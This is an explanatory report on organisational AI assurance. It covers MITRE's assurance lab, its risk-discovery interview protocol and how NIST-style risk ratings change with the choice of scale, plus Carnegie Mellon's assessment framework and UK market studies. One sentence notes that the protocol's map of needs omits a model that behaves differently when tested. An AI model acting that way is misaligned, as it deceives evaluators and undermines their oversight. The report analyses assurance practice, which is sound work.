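# Organisational infrastructure for AI assurance: eliciting needs, sharing practice and testing models securely

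## What is AI assurance, and what does an organisation need to do it?

AI assurance is the work of discovering, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life, so that others can justifiably rely on it. These might be a hospital that buys the system, a regulator deciding whether to allow it, or patients who had no say in its use. The term comes from older fields, mainly software assurance and quality assurance.

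Definitions of AI assurance differ in whether they describe a process or its result. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, which runs research centres for the US federal government, defines it as a process of finding and managing risk so that a system works effectively for the benefit of its stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Defense Department, use the word for the result. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, they define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that the system will do its job without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within a defined scope.

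The word "unacceptable" in that second definition allows for some risk, since no system is free of it. What counts as "sufficient" depends on who has to be satisfied. Kapusta and colleagues consider a system assured only when the relevant stakeholders are confident in it and have accepted its assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. Two buyers can therefore read the same test results and only one of them end up with an assured system. Robbins and colleagues accept this, and warn that some stakeholders may still find the remaining risk too high after the whole process.

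Most large organisations already test software for performance, safety and security, but in separate departments. Kapusta and colleagues describe how these departments can all miss an AI fault. Security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but don't test it with subtly altered sensor data. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, without realising that such data could make the robot move dangerously. Each department approves the robot without testing for this fault.

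### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a single measurement, such as how many of several hundred medical questions a model answers correctly. The score is useful for assurance only when someone can argue that the questions resemble the real work, that the score is high enough for that work, and that it will still hold after the next software update.

An audit checks a system against set criteria and reports the findings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws its distinction between audits and assurance from business accounting, where an auditor verifies a company's records and an assurance engagement also examines how the company produces them. By the same distinction, an AI audit mainly examines what a system does, usually after release, to find where it falls short of the rules. Assurance starts earlier, also examines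 how people designed and built the system, and involves working with them to fix problems. The paper treats audits as one large part of assurance.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for reviews that run through the whole life of a system, but chose "assurance" partly because it sounds voluntary and constructive, while "audit" sounds punitive. A drawback of the constructive approach is that an assessor who helps to repair a system may later have to judge the repairs.

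Certification is a decision by a body with the authority to make it. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), the short version of the paper by Robbins and colleagues, gives the example of a drone maker seeking approval for flight software that uses AI. The developers first write down every rule that applies, including existing guidelines for aircraft software. Those guidelines do not fully cover the AI components, so regulators work with industry and standards bodies to identify and develop the missing rules. Developers, testers and end users then gather evidence from engineering reviews, simulations and flight tests. Each flight test is an evaluation. The regulator certifies the software based on all the evidence, so the certificate's reliability depends on the quality of that evidence. After certification, the regulator monitors the drones in service and the developers keep collecting data on operational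 risks.

### Assuring a model and assuring a system

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters. It buys access to a general-purpose language model from one company, and a second company adds instructions, a search function over patient records and a screen on which a doctor approves each letter. Before any hospital is involved, the first company can test the model's medical knowledge, how often it invents facts and whether a user can prompt it to do something harmful. Those tests will not reveal that the search function sometimes fetches the wrong patient's record, or that by late afternoon the doctor is approving letters without reading them. These are faults of the system, and they would harm patients even if the model had passed every test.

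Robbins and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of an organisation's mission. They say people may understand the general risks of a general-purpose model well, but not the risks of using it for a particular job. MITRE goes further and says that assuring AI "in a general sense" is not particularly useful, or even feasible.

That is right about discharge letters but not as a general rule. Some dangers come with the model whatever product contains it, such as the ability to help an attacker break into computers, and a hospital has neither the expertise nor the access to test for them. Government testers concentrate on the model. Britain's AI Security Institute primarily evaluates general-purpose language models, in several areas critical to security, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A hospital therefore needs evidence about both the model and the product, and has to keep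 that evidence up to date. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the hospital's earlier tests no longer describe the system in use. Kapusta and colleagues accordingly make any declaration of assurance depend on continuing work, with new checks at intervals or after particular events.

MITRE's prototype hospital robot is an example of system-level assurance. The robot finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera, and enters them in the medical record. Robbins and colleagues report that the team singled out two hazards: the robot might mistake one patient for another, which could lead to the wrong treatment, or it might get lost and delay care. The team addressed these mostly by changing what surrounded the AI. It required several independent identity checks, so that a mix-up would take a series of unlikely failures, and added a separate indoor positioning system.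 These additions could fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process. It listed 58 risks for the completed robot and tested them offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants.

The team concluded that it had the risks adequately under control, though some components still needed improvement. MITRE had written the robot's software as well as assessed it, so the case demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about independent scrutiny. The team also counted behaviour that merely wastes patients' and clinicians' time among the risks, which shows how wide the scope of assurance is. Such behaviour hurts nobody, but it might lead a ward to stop using the robot.

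### Who takes part

The developer builds the model or the system on top of it. In the hospital example, one company builds the model and another builds the system. The deployer, here the hospital, puts the system to use. A regulator can permit or forbid that use. A government institute tests models and develops methods, but usually has no power to forbid anything. A third-party evaluator tests the developer's product from outside. The people the system affects may never use it themselves. Kim and colleagues include affected communities among the stakeholders an assessor should hear from. Robbins and colleagues name seven roles, from developers to the monitors who watch a system in use. They give affected people no role, although their robot team considered whether patients would accept the robot. Robbins and colleagues add that the party ultimately accountable for assurance may change as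 a system moves from development into use.

Kim and colleagues use "third party" to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. In debates about general-purpose models, the phrase usually means a separate organisation. Even then, the developer may choose the evaluator, and decides how much of the model the evaluator can see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

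Five organisations come up repeatedly in this field. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Our Research Agenda*, published by AISI, says the institute's purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The current name, used on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches a wider change in federal vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted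 "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Older documents, including some from the summer of 2026, still use CAISI.

The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also works with companies on test tools, including DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a way for agencies to judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. NIST also gives CAISSI the job of representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

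The remaining three are private. METR is a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents (models with tools, left to take many steps towards a goal) carry out long tasks on their own. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of the leading AI developers. Irregular is a security company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. It worked with AISI on a study which found that evaluators must let recent models generate a lot of text per task to see their full cyber abilities.

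### What MITRE's lab set out to provide

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, on 25 March 2024. It planned to serve federal agencies first and private companies later. MITRE (2024) presented the lab as an independent check on clients' own testing and a possible blueprint for a national network. In an overview that August, MITRE (2024) divided the work into three services: discovery, evaluation and management. Each requires something that an ordinary software tester is unlikely to have.

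Discovery comes before any testing. A client brings a piece of technology and an intended use, and the lab works out what could go wrong and which risks matter most for that use. The client may know little about AI, and the developers may never have seen the setting where their software will be used, such as a hospital ward. In trials of the process on five systems, Robbins and colleagues found that the parties had different priorities and used different terms. In an informal conversation, the client is likely to return to the worries it already had. MITRE therefore uses a structured interview protocol, described in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues), that is designed to break the client's problem into parts and widen the range of risks the client considers. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a companion map, sorts 66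 specific assurance needs into 11 categories so that interviewers can ask about needs the client has not thought of. The trials suggested that a client could stop after discovery and still have a report worth acting on.

In the evaluation service, the lab estimates how likely each risk is and how bad its effects would be. For an AI-equipped microscope that helps doctors find cancer, the lab wrote software that changed the images' focus and lighting and added the colour distortion and dark edges that lenses produce. MITRE reports that these changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells, and that the lab suggested refining the product before any clinical use. An assessment of identity-checking systems found, among other things, that face verification worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. The trials, which Robbins and colleagues call lightweight and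 rapid, are evidence that the lab can find faults, but not that the products later did less harm.

Someone had to think of distorting the microscope's images and work out how to do it. A knowledge base is meant to keep investigators from repeating work that others have already done. MITRE's was to hold metrics, datasets, methods and tools, with pointers to similar past investigations. In one trial, however, the problem was that the designers had failed to capture specialist knowledge of the job, and Robbins and colleagues concluded that some concerns will not match any metric the knowledge base is likely to contain.

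Language models also require an isolated test environment, because their behaviour depends heavily on what a client connects to them. To test the discharge-letter assistant properly, a lab would have to load realistic patient records, attach the search function and perhaps let the model write to a database. Doing this on a public service could expose the records, and a mistake on the hospital's live system could affect a patient. MITRE addressed this with SIREN, the Secure Integrated Research Environment, a sandbox in which staff can build and test language-model applications. Robbins and colleagues describe its tools for measuring whether an application retrieves the right documents and how often it makes things up, and its ready-made examples of common designs, including agents. They say much more about trying out applications than about containing a model that misbehaves.

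Management turns the findings into safeguards, monitoring and rules for future changes. The lab records these in an assurance plan, which stays with the system after release. Robbins and colleagues specify 13 components, including who approves each step, which version of each part is in service, and which changes should trigger a new assessment. The hospital robot's plan called for review and automatic testing before any alteration. The team did not put this part of the plan into practice, so this example provides little evidence about the years of upkeep that assurance is supposed to cover.

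MITRE said the lab also had two instrumented rooms for watching people work with AI, and access to a computing cluster of 248 H100 chips, powerful enough to train large models.

It is less clear what the lab offers now. MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, an undated web page, still lists help with identifying needs, running investigations and drafting governance recommendations, at any stage from an idea to a system in use. But another undated page, MITRE's *AI Assurance*, lists only two lab tools: Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI, and ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It omits the knowledge base and SIREN. MITRE may still use both internally, but an outside organisation cannot assume it will have access to them.

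Judging by the public record, the national network has grown slowly. A healthcare assurance lab on MITRE's model opened at the University of Massachusetts in April 2024, within weeks of the original. Two years later, in the *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health and MITRE were still only proposing a collaborative lab for medical research. They reported that medical researchers often rely on custom, in-house tools because they lack shared methods and benchmarks, which the lab would supply.

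## How does an assurance lab find out what a client needs?

A company that makes a discharge-letter assistant may want to show that its letters are "safe" but not know what a tester should measure. Researchers have catalogued many risks of general-purpose models, but practitioners have little guidance on which of them matter for a particular use, as Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*.

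MITRE's lab starts with the structured interview that Ward and colleagues set out in their *Risk Discovery Protocol*. It has 21 steps in four phases, called Understand, Identify, Discover and Prioritize. They scripted most of the questions so that someone with little prior context could run the interview. It takes up to six hours, in two sessions on separate days. Before the first session, the client spends 15 to 30 minutes on written questions and sends the lab any background documents.

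Suppose the company brings its assistant to the lab shortly before a hospital starts using it for 10,000 letters a year. Each year, 40 of those letters will contain a medication error that severely harms the patient. Nobody knows that number yet, so the interviewer has to work with what the company suspects.

### Describing the system

The eight steps of the Understand phase produce a short, standard description of the system. The interviewer begins with the problem the client wants to solve and leaves technical detail until later. The client might answer that doctors spend too long writing letters and that some patients go home without one. The client then chooses a sector from a list (health), an application area (natural language processing) and a stage of maturity (late development). The fifth step is to outline the workflow in three to six stages. In this example, the assistant searches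 the patient's record, drafts a letter and shows it to a doctor for approval. In the last three steps, the client names the type of algorithm, identifies where people take part, and describes what should happen if everything goes well.

For this system, the question about people is probably the most useful, because the lab learns from it that a busy doctor is the only check between a wrong dose and the patient. The question about algorithms is probably the least useful. Its options are reasoning from explicit knowledge, four kinds of machine learning and "other", and developers usually train a language model with several of these methods.

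The interviewer repeats each open-ended answer back, in the client's own words where possible, and asks the client to confirm or correct it. This is tedious but catches misunderstandings early. For example, a developer who wants "accurate" letters may mean letters that match the record, while a doctor may mean letters that give the right treatment even when the record is wrong.

### The client's own concerns

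In the four steps of the Identify phase, the client lists its assurance needs, which are the properties it wants someone to show the system has. The interviewer asks which needs worry the client most, which it has already dealt with, what might go wrong as more people use the system, and whether it has any other concerns. Ward and colleagues include needs already dealt with because they may return and the solutions may help someone else.

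The interviewer asks why each need matters and files the answer under one of seven reasons:

- **Observation:** the client has seen the problem in operation, research or an experiment.
- **Lesson learned:** a review of an incident brought it to light.
- **Inference:** the client assumes it from general experience.
- **Policy:** a written policy requires it.
- **Authority:** a superior demands it, and the client may not know why.
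- **Tradition:** people in the field usually do it.
- **Research:** other people's findings suggest it.

If a doctor caught a wrong dose during the company's own trial, the company's worry about medication errors counts as an observation. A demand from the hospital's management for "explainable" letters might count only as authority. This distinction should help the lab decide where to look first, but the protocol doesn't score it. The later risk calculation treats a concern based on habit the same as one based on a documented failure, and the reason matters only when the client and the interviewer discuss the final order.

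### The map of needs

The interviewer shows the client MITRE's map of needs only in the Discover phase, after the client has given its own list, so the map cannot have shaped that list. The map has 11 categories. The questions in the right-hand column apply them to the discharge-letter assistant.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity-enabled | Meets technical and scientific standards | Can a second team reproduce the test results? |
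| Effective | Achieves what its owners intend | Do doctors spend less time on letters? |
| Secure | Resists unauthorised activity | Could an outsider alter a letter? |
| Governable | Has rules and processes for oversight | Who can order the hospital to stop using it? |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Does the letter give the right dose? |
| Accountable | Someone answers for its workings and corrects its faults | Can a patient get a mistake put right? |
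| Private | Protects personal information | Does it ever fetch the wrong patient's record? |
| Interpretable | Has processes and outputs that make sense to users | Can the doctor trace each statement to the record? |
| Equitable | Addresses disparities between people and groups | Are the letters equally good for patients with unusual conditions? |
| Human-empowered | Draws on human abilities and serves human goals | Does the doctor have time to correct the draft? |
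| Civil | Respects social norms and the public good | What happens to the clerks who used to type the letters? |

*The AI Assurance Landscape* describes how Ward and colleagues built the map. They collected about 50 documents that contained some scheme for AI assurance and picked the ten with the widest coverage. They then separated ideas that the documents had lumped together, merged ideas that differed only in name, and sorted the results into categories. Finally, they checked the map against other documents, chosen at random, until they found nothing more to change.

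This work was necessary because existing schemes group concepts differently. For example, a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues groups safety with security, while NIST's risk framework groups security with resilience and treats safety separately. Ward and colleagues also found that some terms had circular definitions. They tried the map with stakeholders and revised it, but do not report results from that trial.

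The Discover phase has four steps. The interviewer first explains the categories on the map. The client then matches each of its concerns to at least one specific need within a category. The medication errors, for example, come under "reduce harm", in the Safe category. Next, the interviewer presents up to three similar past cases, so as not to overload the client, and asks whether their problems might apply here too. MITRE had not yet built the collection of past cases when it published the protocol, so interviewers had to rely largely on their own experience. Finally, the interviewer goes through the map category by category, asking about needs the client has not mentioned. When they reach "private", the company may realise that it never tested whether the search function can confuse two patients with the same name.

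The map has 71 specific needs according to a note in the protocol, but the glossary lists 66 and uses fewer than 50 different terms for them. "Transparent", for example, appears in seven of the 11 categories, with a slightly different meaning each time. The map is also ageing, since it is based on documents available by mid-2023. None of its specific needs covers the possibility that a model behaves differently when someone tests it. A client could still raise this, because the phase ends with a question about needs missing from the map.

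### Rating the risks

The Prioritize phase has five steps. In the first, a client with ten or more specific needs ranks them by how concerned it is about each and keeps about six. This saves time, but it happens before anyone has rated any risks. If the company has never seen the assistant fetch the wrong record, it may rank the related need tenth and drop it, and dropped needs are not reconsidered in later steps.

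In the second step, the interviewer takes each remaining need and asks for the "worst credible impact" of leaving it unmet. The client rates how severe that impact would be and how often it would happen, explains both ratings, and states how much risk it would accept. The third step is to put the needs in order. The fourth is to repeat the exercise for when the system is in regular use, and in the fifth the client gives advice for others with a similar project.

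The severity scale comes from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), which NIST wrote for information system security. In that guide, "severe" harm to people includes deaths and life-threatening injuries, while "serious" harm is significant but does not involve either. For likelihood, the client chooses one of two scales and uses it for every need.

| Rating | Severity | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
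|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Multiple severe or catastrophic harms | More than 100 times | Every use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic harm | 10 to 100 times | Between every use and 1 use in 10 |
| Moderate | Serious harm | 1 to 10 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Low | Limited harm | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very Low | Negligible harm | Less than once in 10 years | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

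The yearly scale follows NIST's scale for errors, accidents and acts of nature, which has no per-use version. The interviewer then looks up the level of risk in NIST's matrix. In the version below, the rows are severity and the columns are likelihood. The two highest likelihoods share a column because they give the same risk at each severity.

| Severity | Very Low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High or Very High likelihood |
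|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| **High** | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| **Moderate** | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Low** | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |
| **Very Low** | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

In this matrix, the risk rating is never higher than the severity rating, so a limited harm that happens every day is still rated Low, however much damage it does in total.

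The lab suggests an order for the client's needs by comparing each risk with the level the client would accept. Its report template numbers Very Low as 1, Low as 3 and Moderate as 5, and keeps the even numbers for ratings in between. High would then be 7. A need with a Moderate risk and a Low tolerance scores +2, meaning the risk is above the acceptable level. The needs with the highest scores go first, though the client can reorder the list if it gives its reasons.

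### How the choice of scale changes the order

Even if the company knew the true figures, its risk rating would depend on which frequency scale it used. The medication errors cause severe harm, so their severity is High. They happen 40 times a year, which is High on the yearly scale, so the matrix gives a High risk. But 40 harms in 10,000 uses is one in 250, which is Low on the per-use scale, so the matrix gives a Low risk for the same severity.

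Adding a second fault shows how this affects the priorities. One letter in five leaves out a follow-up appointment, and the resulting delay causes harm that the company rates as serious, which is Moderate on the severity scale. The company will accept a Low risk for both faults.

| Fault | Scale | Likelihood | Risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication error | Per year | High | High (7) | +4 |
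| Missing appointment | Per year | Very High | Moderate (5) | +2 |
| Missing appointment | Per use | High | Moderate (5) | +2 |
| Medication error | Per use | Low | Low (3) | 0 |

Medication errors come first on the yearly scale but second on the per-use scale, where they are already at an acceptable level. If the company used the per-use scale, it might reasonably do nothing about them, even though the assistant and the number of injured patients are the same.

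The ratings differ because the boundaries on both scales are a factor of ten apart, and the scales agree only for a system that people use 100 times a year. Each tenfold increase in use raises the yearly rating by one level, up to the top of the scale, but doesn't change the per-use rating. With *N* uses a year, the yearly rating is therefore about log₁₀(*N*/100) levels higher than the per-use rating, which is two levels for the assistant. At a million uses a year, the difference is four levels. An error that severely harms one user in 2,000 would then be rated Very Low per use, although it would severely harm 500 people a year.

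In a footnote, Ward and colleagues warn against directly comparing risk levels from different scales, but they expect the resulting priorities to be similar, if not identical. The example shows that the order of priorities can reverse. They also note that a client may accept a different level of risk depending on the scale, which could offset some of the difference. In the example, though, the company would have to lower its tolerance for medication errors to Very Low just to give them the same priority as the missing appointments.

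The choice also affects the fourth step, in which the client forecasts the risks of regular use. Suppose the hospital first tries the assistant on 100 letters a year. At the same error rate, a severe harm would occur about once every two and a half years, which is Low on both scales. When the hospital moves to 10,000 letters, the yearly rating rises to High but the per-use rating stays Low, so a client using the per-use scale would see no reason to change its answer.

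The yearly scale suits a hospital that has to answer for the total harm, while the per-use scale makes it easier to compare two products or tell a patient the risk. But few patients would call a one-in-250 chance of severe harm low. A lab could avoid the problem by asking how often people will use the system and calculating both ratings itself.

The severity scale is also ambiguous, because its top level is for "multiple" severe harms, and 40 severe injuries a year could arguably belong there. The risk would then be Very High on the yearly scale and Moderate on the per-use scale. This counts the number of injuries twice, as severity and as likelihood, and the protocol has no rule against it.

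### MITRE's completed cases

An August 2024 overview by MITRE describes three completed cases: the cancer microscope, the identity-checking systems and the hospital robot. The team found the widest range of problems in the identity-checking systems, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed several of them. Besides the differences between demographic groups, the systems did not capture faces and documents consistently, and it was unclear how they reached their decisions. Staff might rely on the systems blindly if they expected too much of them, or hardly use them if they expected too little. False data could also fool the document checks, and for high-security uses MITRE suggested looking up each document in an online database.

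The robot's two main hazards were mixing up patients and getting lost. Getting lost mostly wasted time, but MITRE expected it to happen often. If the team had called that harm "limited", the risk would have been Low at most on NIST's matrix. The team still treated both hazards as critical, which fits MITRE's view that the mission's needs should influence the ranking. To prevent mix-ups, the team borrowed checks that hospitals already use, such as reading the patient's wristband and confirming their name and date of birth.

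MITRE's two accounts differ on when the team counted the robot's 58 risks. According to the more detailed June paper, the team counted them after changing the design. According to the August overview, the team found and ranked all 58 before fixing the top two. If the June version is right, the figure includes risks that the fixes introduced, and it does not show how many problems a first round of discovery can find.

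These cases are weak evidence for the interview itself. MITRE reports hardly any of the ratings behind the priorities, and doesn't say how many problems were found through the interview rather than in later testing. The team learned that one fault can lead to several kinds of harm, with different severities and likelihoods, and that several faults can lead to the same harm. The protocol simplifies this by rating a single impact for each need.

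### Whose answers the lab gets

The protocol defines the stakeholder as the lab's direct customer, and many of its questions assume that this customer is building the system. In the microscope case, MITRE reported to the company that made the product, and in the robot case it had written the software itself. Interviewing developers makes sense because they know the system best, but they also have a reason to want the lab to find few problems.

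How the protocol ranks needs makes this more serious, because the client also decides how much risk to tolerate. On the yearly scale, the company could reduce the gap for medication errors from +4 to zero by declaring that it accepts a High risk, without disputing any injury. The interviewer can ask for reasons and point out contradictions, and the lab writes the recommendations, but the protocol does not specify who is entitled to accept a risk on a patient's behalf.

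Patients may not take part. The lab lets the client bring other people who can speak about the project's concerns, but the client chooses them. In the fourth step of the Prioritize phase, the interviewer asks the client to consider whether end users might have different worries. The end users of the discharge-letter assistant are doctors, so even a conscientious answer could leave out patients. The map lists the participation of affected communities as a need, but this has no effect unless the client picks it.

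A lab could repeat the interview with doctors, patients and the hospital's managers, and compare the lists. That would take several more days, and patients would struggle with questions about algorithms. An easier option, suggested in MITRE's description of its wider process, is to let stakeholders try early prototypes, even paper ones. For example, a patient who cannot rate a likelihood can still notice that a letter does not say when to stop taking a drug.

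### How far to trust the ratings

The example assumed that the company knew how many patients the assistant would harm. Real clients rarely know this, especially before release. NIST says that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence, experience and judgement, not statistical probabilities. It also cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and that a rating near a boundary can change the priorities. The company could not justify guessing nine severe harms a year rather than 11, but a guess of nine makes the risk Moderate, while 11 makes it High and doubles the gap from +2 to +4.

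Deliberate attacks are even harder to rate. NIST has a separate method for them, in which assessors consider the attacker's capability, intent and targets. They then estimate how likely an attack is and, separately, how likely it is to do damage. Under MITRE's protocol, the client gives a single frequency, whether the cause is a software error or a hacker. This is quicker, but a client with no experience of attacks has little to base an answer on.

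This difficulty extends beyond MITRE. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring system, says the field has no established way to combine likelihood, impact and relevance to governance into a reproducible score for AI risk.

"Worst credible impact" leaves even more room for disagreement, because the protocol does not define "credible". One engineer might think of a patient who dies after a rare drug interaction, perhaps once in 20 years. That is High severity and Very Low likelihood, so the risk is Low. A colleague might consider this far-fetched and think instead of serious side effects that patients suffer five times a year. That is Moderate severity and Moderate likelihood, so the risk is Moderate. The engineer who thought of the worse outcome therefore gives the need a lower priority. Rating both scenarios and keeping the higher result would solve this, but the interview would take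 longer.

The ratings may be poor, but they are easier to challenge than unexplained scores because the protocol has the interviewer record a reason for each one. A reader of the lab's report can see that the company based its estimate on a small trial, and can reject the estimate.

The protocol dates from October 2024. It is labelled version 1.0 on the cover but 1.1 twice in the text, and the web page where Ward and colleagues published it still offered version 1.0 in February 2026. A limited search found no later version and no trial of the protocol's reliability. Two teams could run a basic trial without much difficulty by interviewing the same client separately and comparing the six or so needs each reported. Without such a trial, a client cannot know how much its list of priorities depends on who asked the questions.

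## What do other studies of assurance needs find?

In MITRE's interview, one customer gives most of the answers and usually speaks for everyone else. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed an assessment with separate questions for six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities a system affects. Other researchers have studied whole sectors by interviewing officials, holding roundtables or pairing companies with testers. Their findings overlap, and some of the differences come from how each team collected its evidence.

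### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues started from the published research on tools for responsible AI and looked for what those tools lacked. This gave them five requirements. An assessment should:

- examine both how people built the system and what it does, because researchers had mostly studied the two separately
- cover every stage of a project and everyone with a stake in it, because many tools concentrate on the technical stages and treat end users as an afterthought
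- give instructions that an assessor can follow, because many frameworks stop at principles
- recommend specific improvements, because existing standards are few and broad
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective, because about two-thirds of existing tools offer none.

These are gaps that researchers saw in other researchers' tools, which may not be the gaps that bother a hospital or a bank.

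The assessor first finds a named person for each role. A responsibility matrix then lists the six roles against the stages of the project, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use. Each cell records how much responsibility that role had at that stage. Kim and colleagues left the cells blank because the answers differ between projects. For the discharge-letter assistant, an assessor might find that the developers and the hospital each thought the other was checking letters after release.

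The assessor also uses the matrix to see which stages to ask each person about. Everyone gets the same general questions, such as what they were responsible for and what they would change, followed by questions for their role. The assessor asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, and deployers how they would know when to withdraw the model. Members of affected communities get only two main questions: how the model could affect them, and what part they play in assessing its impact.

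The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a "maturity matrix" to score each topic's process and outcome separately, from 1 (Lagging) to 4 (Industry-Leading). For example, one topic is how well a system fits an organisation's work. The process scores 1 if the team never considered how people do the job today, and the outcome scores 1 if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. The two scores can differ because a careful team can still build something worse than what it replaces. To make recommendations, the assessor looks at what the next level up requires.

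The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system, so a company cannot get a better grade by withholding its records.

### Early tests on two systems

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn, and on a system for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four employees about the first and seven people, including three end users, about the second. Each interview lasted one to two hours. The first case helped them draft the maturity matrix and find gaps in their questions, which they fixed before starting the second.

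The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Staff had changed during both projects, so some interviewees could not explain early decisions.

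The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation of the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, recruited through professional contacts. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it was too high-level, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a large car company thought internal teams know the business and the system better than outside assessors, and so could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside assessment.

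The trial supports the modest claim that asking people in several roles about a project can reveal why it went wrong. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they hardly tested the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. They also had no comparison group, and a less structured conversation might have revealed the same problems. Their argument that an assessment at the start would have reduced the cost of the tagging tool's failure is plausible, but they made it already knowing that the tool had failed.

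They also did not interview anyone from an affected community. One of the housing system's end users, who worked with people in need of housing, doubted that those people would understand the questions "at all".

### Barriers in the British assurance market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) instead examines what holds back firms that sell independent assurance. The government drew on an economic analysis, research it commissioned, and roundtables with industry, regulators and the bodies that oversee quality standards. A separate roundtable with assurance providers covered auditors' skills. The roadmap does not give the number of participants or attribute particular views to them. It names four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

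The first is that a buyer cannot easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. Technical standards are still developing, so it is often unclear what a firm should check a system against. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

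Skills are scarce because the work combines machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the client's field. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

Assurance firms also struggle to get information from their clients. A client may be protecting commercial secrets, prioritising delivery or unaware that its system is risky. It may also fear sharing more information than necessary, which is reasonable when there is no agreement on what an assessor needs.

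The last barrier, innovation, is the difficulty of developing methods to test increasingly capable systems. Assurance firms see little of how developers build these systems, have few places to do research with those developers, and get little reward from the market for investing in new methods.

These difficulties mostly affect sellers. An earlier UK government market study, from November 2024, also reported that many buyers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied or the value of assurance. If the hospital saw no value in assurance, it would not hire even a well-qualified firm with full access.

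### Defence, intelligence and policing

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on buyers. It comes from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London, where one author is based. The researchers reviewed published guidance and carried out 15 interviews between August and October 2025, mainly with government representatives and suppliers.

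They found large differences within what outsiders might regard as a single sector. Intelligence agencies adopted AI before there was much of an assurance market, so they built their own processes and use outside tools only for specialised tasks. The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment but less expertise in AI, and several interviewees called outside help "critical". Police forces are mostly at an early stage. They had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

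Karner and colleagues list six challenges for suppliers and eight for buyers. Several also appear in the government's roadmap, including scarce skills, restricted information and the lack of any certificate for good suppliers. Others are commercial. Buyers' procurement is slow, and one interviewee said "You can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks." Small firms also hesitate to build a product for a pilot that may lead to no further work.

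Secrecy makes this sector's problems worse. A police force cannot describe a sensitive operation to the whole market, so it tends to return to the few companies that already have clearance. Some officials also distrust any assurance done entirely outside government control.

Some interviewees took assurance to mean narrow technical testing, while others meant a compliance process or something much wider. Some organisations had not worked out which uses of AI were riskiest, so they could not tell how much assurance each use needed. Buyers needed help with many kinds of AI, but suppliers concentrated on the most advanced models.

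The paper considers laboratories like MITRE's as one solution. Government bodies could share such a lab's staff and equipment, but a busy lab could delay everyone. If it tested mainly commercial models, it might also miss faults that appear only when someone connects a model to military equipment.

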